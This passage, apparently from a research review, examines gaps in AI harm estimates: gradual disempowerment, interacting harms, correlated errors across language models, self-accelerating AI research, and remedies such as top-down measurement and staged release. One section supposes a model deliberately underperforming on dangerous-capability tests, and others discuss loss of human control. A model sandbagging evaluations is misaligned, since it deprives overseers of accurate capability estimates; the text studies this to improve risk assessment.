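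The main objection is that elections, markets and courts exist to correct this kind of drift. Voters can remove a government that ignores them, and customers can leave a company that serves them badly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. People who feel threatened by a technology also organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, with little lasting effect, and in 2023 striking American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. The European Union's welfare systems and labour rights may also absorb job losses better than American institutions, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

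Kulveit and colleagues reply that one institution can correct another only while it still answers to people itself. A government can tax automated companies, but if it comes to depend on those taxes, its citizens have less influence over it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people act before the institutions they would use stop needing them. Jedlička sees danger too, and expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Models that leave out resistance may therefore overestimate the likelihood of quiet decline and underestimate the likelihood of conflict.

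This pathway is easy to leave out because it is slow, it runs through institutions, and nobody collects data on it. The evidence for it is mostly argument. Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has risen since ChatGPT appeared, so the third step has barely begun. Writing about armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice the loss of control until they had already given up their authority, and says that the idea still needs a formal definition. A theory that predicts few visible signs until it is too late is hard to test. But if AI took over a large share of the work in some country, and voters there could still change policy and tax the proceeds, that would be good evidence against the theory.

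### Harms that weaken other defences

Suppose a country faces a 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down its hospitals and laboratories, and a 1% chance of a dangerous epidemic. If the two are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, which is once in 10,000 years. But if an epidemic is 20 times more likely in a year when the laboratories are down, because nobody detects the early cases, the chance of both is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is once in 500 years.

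An analyst who studied only epidemics would hardly notice the link, because it raises their overall probability from 1% to just 1.19%. Its effect on expected deaths depends on how bad the combination is. Suppose the attack and the epidemic would each kill 1,000 people if they happened separately:

| Deaths if both happen | Expected deaths a year, risks independent | Expected deaths a year, epidemic 20 times likelier after an attack |
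|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the two tolls add up) | 20 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 (nobody can contain the epidemic) | 120 | 2,018 |

Ignoring the link makes the estimate about a tenth too low if the death tolls simply add up, but 17 times too low if the country can't contain an epidemic without its hospitals. An estimate that also ignores the possibility of a million deaths comes to 20, which is 100 times too low.

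One harm can also make another less likely. If the attack put health officials on alert and halved the chance of an epidemic, the joint risk would be 0.005%, half of what it would be if the two events were independent.

Engineers have long known about this problem. One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, disabled all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations still often calculate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Boeing argued that a system on its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the new version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and several fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they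 treat a model's test scores as evidence that a hospital or company using it will be safe. They also reject discussion of the risk from hypothetical future AI, so their evidence supports this criticism of the method but not Kasirzadeh's scenario.

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes an interaction specific to AI. Governments and companies are starting to use language models for difficult decisions such as planning policy, where mistakes are hard to spot. When mistakes go undetected, people trust the models more than they should, so they check less and use the models more. The harm then grows faster than the number of uses. Pilditch doesn't measure how strong this effect is.

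Interactions between harms are easy to omit because they fall between disciplines, with security specialists modelling cyberattacks and epidemiologists modelling epidemics. Evidence from reactors and aircraft makes it very likely that some AI harms interact, but nobody has measured how much one raises the chance of another. Researchers could start with past cyberattacks and check whether fraud, disease outbreaks or deaths from other causes rose afterwards compared with similar places that were not attacked. If they did not, treating the risks as independent would be a reasonable approximation.

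### Many institutions, similar mistakes

An estimate of average losses per bank can't distinguish occasional failures from a collapse of every bank at once. If 100 banks each have a 1% chance a year that the AI system they use to approve loans makes a ruinous error, an average of one bank fails a year. If the errors are independent, about one bank fails in a typical year and the others can take over its customers. If all the banks use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, no bank fails in 99 years out of 100, and all of them fail in the other year.

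Using AI from different companies would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

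Some of this agreement occurs because the same questions are hard for all the models, which makes them agree more often than chance predicts even if nothing else connects them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) therefore argues that claims of excessive agreement depend on the baseline. The source of the agreement matters for explaining the errors and for deciding whether more varied models would reduce them. It matters less to a bank that wants a second opinion, because a second model is of little use if it fails on the same cases.

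In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one, about 3% in each case and far above the rate predicted from the average correlation.

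Forecasting shows more directly how shared errors could affect decisions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.77 on average, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Under the standard formula for averaging, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. But an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation without any fault in the models.

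Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT came out, and found none in the forecasts on a prediction website. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The site's users were also better forecasters than any of the models, and less skilled people might defer to AI more.

Shared judgement can harm people even when no system crashes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the companies ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so accurate recruiters would all have rejected them too. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which applicants gain on average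 when companies use the same system, because about as many people find work and those with several offers can choose between them.

The clearest route to catastrophe is through finance. In 2010, interactions between many firms' trading algorithms wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell note that people reversed the damage afterwards, but that this may not always be possible.

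Experiments with AI traders are more reassuring than the test scores. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value in a kind of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Their final results also varied less than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that this stability may reflect too little variety among the agents in such experiments. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents copied each other less than people do, and another study in which models copied analysts' ratings. Nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) fed decisions made by AI models into a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash.

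Regulators lack the data to say how close real markets are to that number. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025), a report to the G20, includes a case study on firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board considers such dependence and correlated trading particularly hard to monitor. This pathway also involves a spillover, because each firm that sensibly picks the most accurate model for itself leaves the whole market more exposed. There is strong evidence that models share errors, but the evidence that this would cause a crash comes only from simulations. Live data showing that AI traders act less alike than the people they replace would count against this pathway.

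### AI that speeds up AI research

Models of misuse usually treat an AI system's abilities as fixed. But if AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them further, those abilities change while analysts are still working out what the earlier system could do.

AI is already improving quickly. The evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR put that length at about an hour and estimated that it had been doubling about every seven months. Models have since completed much longer tasks. The tasks are mostly in software, which is much of the work of AI research.

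If AI systems sped up the research that improves them, this feedback would make AI progress accelerate. But better data, more computing power or a discovery people made with little help from AI could do the same, so acceleration alone would not show that the feedback was strong.

Speeding up one part of research does not speed up the whole by as much. If a team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments, AI that made coding instantaneous would only double its speed. Research also needs new ideas, and a model that writes code well may not produce them.

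The share of each improvement that returns as a further improvement (f in the feedback formula) is unknown. Jedlička also criticises a model of self-improving AI for assuming that limited resources are the only outside disruption, since governments and public opposition could also interrupt the process. The clearest evidence against strong feedback would be AI doing a growing share of the research without progress accelerating.

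Harm estimates omit a strong feedback loop partly because it would not be a harm in itself. It would make other pathways more dangerous by giving criminals stronger tools and leaving less time to study those tools before the next ones arrived. It would also give defenders stronger tools and could speed up safety research, so for some harms it is unclear whether the loop would raise or lower the risk.

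### When AI affects the measurement

The faster AI develops, the more researchers depend on AI to evaluate it, and this can bias the results. Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others. The marker accepted wrong answers when it made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. It overrated some models from its own company especially strongly. Using several models as markers is a weaker check than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged the same pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models alone. Risk estimates already rely on AI in this way. Murray and colleagues used a model to simulate experts for eight of their nine types of attack.

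Nobody intended these errors, but a system could also do worse work for some purposes than for others without any sign of it. If a model held back in this way during a test of dangerous abilities, researchers would underestimate how much it could help an attacker. Repeating the test would only narrow the interval around the wrong number, as in the invented example of the users and bystanders. Risk models omit this pathway because, unusually, the model being assessed helps to produce the estimate. Developers can check for the problem by giving a model matched tasks under different descriptions. Similar scores would be evidence against it, provided the model did not recognise the check.

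### Stories without numbers

These pathways, like other unproved ones, are open to the objection that unquantified stories can inflate risk without limit. Chin, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, observes that people mostly describe it in vague terms. The factor of 20 in the example of the cyberattack and the epidemic was invented, and could as easily have been 5 or 50.

Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. If each of Kulveit and colleagues' six steps has an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 26% chance. At 50% a step, the chance is below 2%. Someone who finds every step plausible may therefore still overestimate the probability of the conclusion. But people could lose control of their institutions in ways that skip some of the steps, so the outcome could be likely even if this version of it is not.

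Some indirect risks have limits. The chance of two events happening together can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. If a cyberattack and an epidemic each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is 0.01% if they are independent, and a link between them can raise it to at most 1%. Similarly, a shared AI model can't cause more institutions to fail than rely on it. Analysts who know these limits can reject claims that exceed them without knowing how strong the link is.

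Gradual disempowerment has no such ceiling yet, because nobody has put a defensible number on any of its steps. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and calls for simulations and ways to detect that society is approaching one. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and to find the point after which people can't regain that influence. Without that work, an analyst can't add gradual disempowerment to a total in dollars or deaths, and a low total for cyberattacks and biological weapons is no evidence of how likely gradual disempowerment is.

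## How can an estimate allow for pathways that nobody has listed?

Researchers cannot calculate the size of a pathway that nobody has thought of, but they can sometimes discover that something is missing before they know what it is. Regulators can also make decisions that remain sound if something turns out to be missing. The method with the best record is to measure the total directly and compare it with the sum of the listed parts.

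### Measuring the total

Natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Some of it escapes from wells, tanks and pipelines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates these losses from the bottom up, multiplying the number of each kind of component by its average leak and adding up the results.

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, checked the EPA's 2015 figure of 8.1 million tonnes. They relied mainly on measurements from just downwind of whole sites, which include all the methane a site releases, whether or not anyone has listed the source. Their total was 13 million tonnes, 63% higher. In nine areas that produced about a third of the country's gas, their estimates agreed, within the uncertainty, with top-down estimates made by measuring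 methane in the air over a whole region.

The EPA's interval ended at about 10 million tonnes, and theirs began at about 12 million. When they updated the figure for gas production with newer measurements of each component, they got a result within about 10% of the EPA's. More accurate numbers for the listed items would therefore have left most of the gap, as in the invented example of the users and bystanders.

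Alvarez and colleagues think the missing methane came mostly from malfunctions. The equipment was on the EPA's list, but the measurements behind the EPA's averages had largely missed failing equipment. An aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites found large plumes at about 4% of them, and 90% of these came from hatches and vents on storage tanks. Ground teams also need a company's permission to measure its equipment, and companies with cleaner sites may be more willing to give it.

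Satellite measurements have since confirmed the gap. *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends* (Estrada, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) puts oil and gas emissions at 12.5 million tonnes a year for 2019–2024 (range 10.3 to 15.0 million), 64% above the EPA's 7.6 million. The MethaneSAT satellite found emissions about 50% above official estimates on average, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*. Its project lead, Steven Hamburg, also co-authored the 2018 study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

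A top-down estimate shows how much is missing but doesn't identify the source. Estrada and colleagues started with the EPA's map of emissions, used a model of the winds to predict the satellite's measurements, and adjusted the map until the predictions fitted. They divided the result among industries by scaling every listed source in a grid square by the same ratio. Suppose the EPA lists 60 tonnes from cattle and 40 from gas wells in one square, and the satellite data imply 150. The method attributes 90 tonnes to cattle and 60 to gas wells, even if one broken tank released all of the extra 50.

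The check can also lower an estimate. Estrada and colleagues found that oil and gas emissions were 20% below the EPA's figure in California and 121% above it in Texas. Some states also compile their own inventories. A preprint, *No detectable inflection point in U.S. oil and gas methane emissions*, reports that among the highest-emitting states, these inventories agree with satellite measurements in states with a greenhouse gas target and are too low by a factor of about four in states without one. States with targets have more reason to count carefully, though they may differ in other ways.

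The gap remained after it was found. A new US inventory, designed to be comparable with the EPA's, still estimates oil and gas emissions at 7.7 million tonnes a year. As of 2025, the US government had also stopped reporting its emissions to the United Nations.

### Which AI harms have a measurable total?

Methane from every source mixes in the same air, and oil and gas supply about a quarter of US emissions, including natural ones. Even so, the missing part was only about a tenth of the total. Few AI harms come close to that:

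| Harm | Total that someone could measure | What hides AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Metered supply to data centres | Companies rarely publish how much goes to AI |
| Fewer jobs for young people | Payroll and tax records | Remote work, trade and the state of the economy |
| Fraud | Surveys that ask people about all their losses | Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI |
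| Suicide | Death records | Ordinary changes from year to year |
| An epidemic or loss of control | None, because it has not happened | — |

US suicides rose by nearly 5% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT raised or lowered suicides by 1%, that would mean about 500 more or fewer deaths a year, but the change would be hard to see in the national total.

The downwind measurements suggest that it would be more practical to measure a total for something smaller than a country. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies for all their losses from computer crime, by any route, and compare the answer with the total losses from the attacks in a risk model. A large difference would reveal a gap even if nobody knew which attacks were missing, but it would not show how much of the gap was due to AI.

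### Releasing AI in stages

Where a total is unavailable or too noisy, researchers can compare places that have a technology with places that don't have it yet. Facebook's spread from college to college happened to allow such a comparison, but its main weakness is that elite universities got Facebook first. An AI company could choose the order at random, releasing a product in half of a country's regions first and in the rest a year later.

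Randomly assigning a technology to whole groups, such as regions, reveals effects that spread between the people or firms within them. Suppose a region has ten accounting firms with 100 workers each, and researchers give an AI system to five of them. Those five win customers from the other firms and hire 5 people each, while the other five cut 15 jobs each. The firms with AI now employ 105 people each and the others 85, so the system seems to create jobs, even though the region has lost 50 jobs overall. Comparing the region with one where no firm had the system would show the loss.

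An AI tutor could similarly change the work that teachers set or how much classmates help each other. A trial would include these effects if it assigned whole schools, much as the Bradford trial of social media limits assigns whole year groups.

Such trials need far more pupils, because pupils in the same school resemble each other and each one adds less information. The number of pupils required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 6. A trial with 4,000 pupils could usually detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations if it assigned them individually, but the effect would have to be about 0.22 if it assigned 40 whole schools. Recruiting ten times as many pupils from the same 40 schools would hardly help, so the trial would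 need more schools.

Staged release also delays the benefits for everyone in the later groups, and rivals may take the company's customers in the meantime. People in the waiting regions can use another company's AI, which shrinks the measured difference between regions. Higher prices for memory chips affect every region at once, so no comparison of regions would show them. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the product, so a one-year gap could reveal changes in hiring or exam results but not a harm that develops as slowly as lead's. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't release it in stages.

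### Writing disasters for insurers to price

No comparison group can reveal a catastrophe that has never happened, so researchers have to imagine it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this systematically. Their precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. The proposal for AI has four steps:

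1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who work separately from the writers, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have already happened, and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

If underwriters judge that a story has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss, it adds $100 million a year to the total. If there is a 30% chance that analysts would have thought of it anyway, an estimate made without the exercise is too low by $70 million a year on average. A good story also includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so it can help people find a safeguard even if the probability is wrong.

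The danger is that writers can invent disasters without end. To guard against this, Carpenter and colleagues rely partly on the underwriters, who have no stake in a story and can give it a probability close to zero. Their mathematical model also averages the stories within a category and adds only across categories, so a tenth story about car bombs refines the figure for car bombs instead of being added to it. Finally, they propose that the agency write another story only if the expected benefit of better estimates and new safeguards exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. They concede that the agency might never reach a stopping point under this rule, since AI and human ingenuity may keep producing new kinds of threat.

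The choice of categories can change an estimate tenfold. Suppose ten scenarios describe different ways an epidemic could start, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year. Treating them as versions of one event gives a total chance of 1 in 1,000, but treating them as separate events gives about 1 in 100. Underwriters have to judge which wider class of events each scenario represents, because the chance of an exact scenario, such as a bomb on one particular corner at 11 o'clock on one particular morning, is practically nil.

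The terrorism exercise is also a precedent for only half of the method, because it mainly asks insurers what an attack would cost them rather than how likely one is, which is harder to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Underwriters may be too anxious, which would distort the estimate most early on, when there are few other stories to average with. Writers may keep inventing disasters that resemble past ones. Attackers could learn from published stories, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose something people had not imagined. The paper presents a model but no trial, so nobody knows yet how well the method works for AI.

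One test would be to record the surprises of the next few years and count how many were already among the stories. Researchers could also estimate the total number of pathways with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 pathways and the other 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the pathways that exist, there are 100, and the two lists together cover only 58 of them. In practice both teams will find the obvious pathways and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. The method also doesn't measure how harmful the 42 unlisted pathways are. But even a rough estimate is useful, because Jackson and colleagues report that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough.

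### Saying what an estimate leaves out

Analysts who know about a gap can at least describe it. Alvarez and colleagues had too little evidence to revise the EPA's figure for leaks from local gas networks, so they kept it, labelled it a lower bound and noted that it excluded losses beyond customers' meters. That warning was useful, because satellite data later suggested that urban methane emissions were up to 80% above the EPA's inventory, according to ABC News' *Methane emissions from US urban areas 'widely' underestimated, satellite observations suggest* (2026). Those emissions also come from other sources, such as landfills.

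Naming a gap is not enough if readers can't tell how much it matters. *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, Andersen and Clubb's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, estimated that each gram of lead emitted in a city does €1.50 of damage through lost IQ. The chapter stated that this figure left out heart disease in adults but gave no range for it, so readers could not tell that the omitted damage might be enormous.

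A fuller statement would give each omission a range and compare the result with the decision at hand. The company imagined earlier, with $500 million a year in expected losses from nine types of attack and a $1 billion limit, could publish a table like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

| Item | Effect on yearly losses |
|---|---|
| Nine types of attack | $500 million |
| Other types of attack | Adds $100 million to $700 million |
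| Defenders who also use AI | Subtracts $50 million to $300 million |
| Deaths from attacks on hospitals | 0 to 30 deaths, not in the total |
| Total in dollars | $300 million to $1.15 billion |

The company could prove it is under the limit by showing that other types of attack add less than $550 million, because the total would then stay below $1 billion even if defenders gained as little as possible. Research on those attacks is therefore more useful than narrowing the interval for the nine types. The table also shows that the limit doesn't count deaths, which may matter more to the public than the dollar total.

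### Multiplying by a safety factor

None of this helps with a gap that nobody suspects. One response is to multiply the estimate of harm by a fixed number. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a safe daily dose for people, commonly by taking the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals and dividing it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. The EPA can divide by up to 10 again if important studies are missing, and this extra factor is the closest equivalent to a margin for unlisted pathways.

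Any such number can be criticized as arbitrary. Toxicology's factors also began as round numbers, but scientists have since compared them with data on many chemicals. For unlisted pathways, the only comparison is with past revisions, such as the 63% for methane or the sixfold increase for intact forest, and an average of such famous cases would exaggerate the usual error.

A multiplier that is accurate on average can still be wrong for individual cases. Multiplying the EPA's methane figures by 1.64 would correct the national total for oil and gas, but it would make California's figure about twice as high as the satellite estimate and leave Texas's about a quarter too low. A multiplier also cannot correct the estimate for a harm that analysts have entered as zero, as the government in effect did with leaded petrol. And it penalizes a company that searched hard for pathways as much as one that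 did not.

Toxicologists avoid some of these problems because they use the factor to set a limit, not to predict how many people will fall ill. A regulator could do the same with AI by leaving the estimate unchanged and requiring it to fall well below the limit. The margin could be smaller for companies that had passed tests of completeness, such as the comparison of independent lists. Its size would still be a political choice, and a large margin would keep some useful products off the market.

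### Acting before the estimate is complete

Andersen and Clubb argue that governments should act on evidence that falls short of proof. This is how they interpret the European Union's treaty, which makes precaution a principle of environmental policy. For a poorly understood substance, they suggest starting from the harm to heavily exposed workers and assuming that smaller doses do proportionally less harm. This would have given a far better estimate for lead than zero, but it would raise a false alarm about a substance that is harmless at low doses.

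Whether to act early depends heavily on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 10 units a year, and there is a 20% chance that it also does 40 units of harm a year. A three-year study will show whether it does that harm, and the study can be done with the product on or off sale.

| | Harm stops when sales stop | Harm continues for 10 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of selling during the study | 30 | 30 |
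| Expected harm of selling during the study | 20% × 3 × 40 = 24 | 20% × 13 × 40 = 104 |
| Better choice | Sell now (by 6) | Wait (by 74) |
| Chance of harm above which waiting is better | 25% | About 6% |

The two columns use the same evidence and differ only in how long the harm persists. Greater persistence lowers the chance needed to justify waiting by about three quarters. CFCs and lead belong in the right-hand column, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and lead stays in soil and bones. PCBs, which are long-lived industrial chemicals, belong there too. According to Andersen and Clubb, they cost billions of euros to clean up, although the damage they have done is still largely unknown.

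Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If each unit of benefit were a life saved by better diagnosis, a three-year delay would lead to 30 more deaths. A rule that forbids any action with a possible irreversible harm would therefore forbid both selling and waiting.

An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so many of that model's harms are reversible, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Some harms also become harder to reverse with time, for example if hospitals stop training staff to work without AI. A case for early release based on reversibility has to include a plan for noticing harm and the power to stop it.

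Sometimes nobody can learn about a harm until the product is in use, so waiting provides no information about it. Releasing the product to a tenth of the regions would cut both the benefits and the harm to a tenth. In the right-hand column, three years of this small release would produce an average net loss of 7.4 units (10.4 of harm minus 3 of benefits). If the product proved safe, as it would four times out of five, the whole country would gain 10 units a year from then on. The small release would make up for its loss within a year, provided that somebody was measuring the harm.
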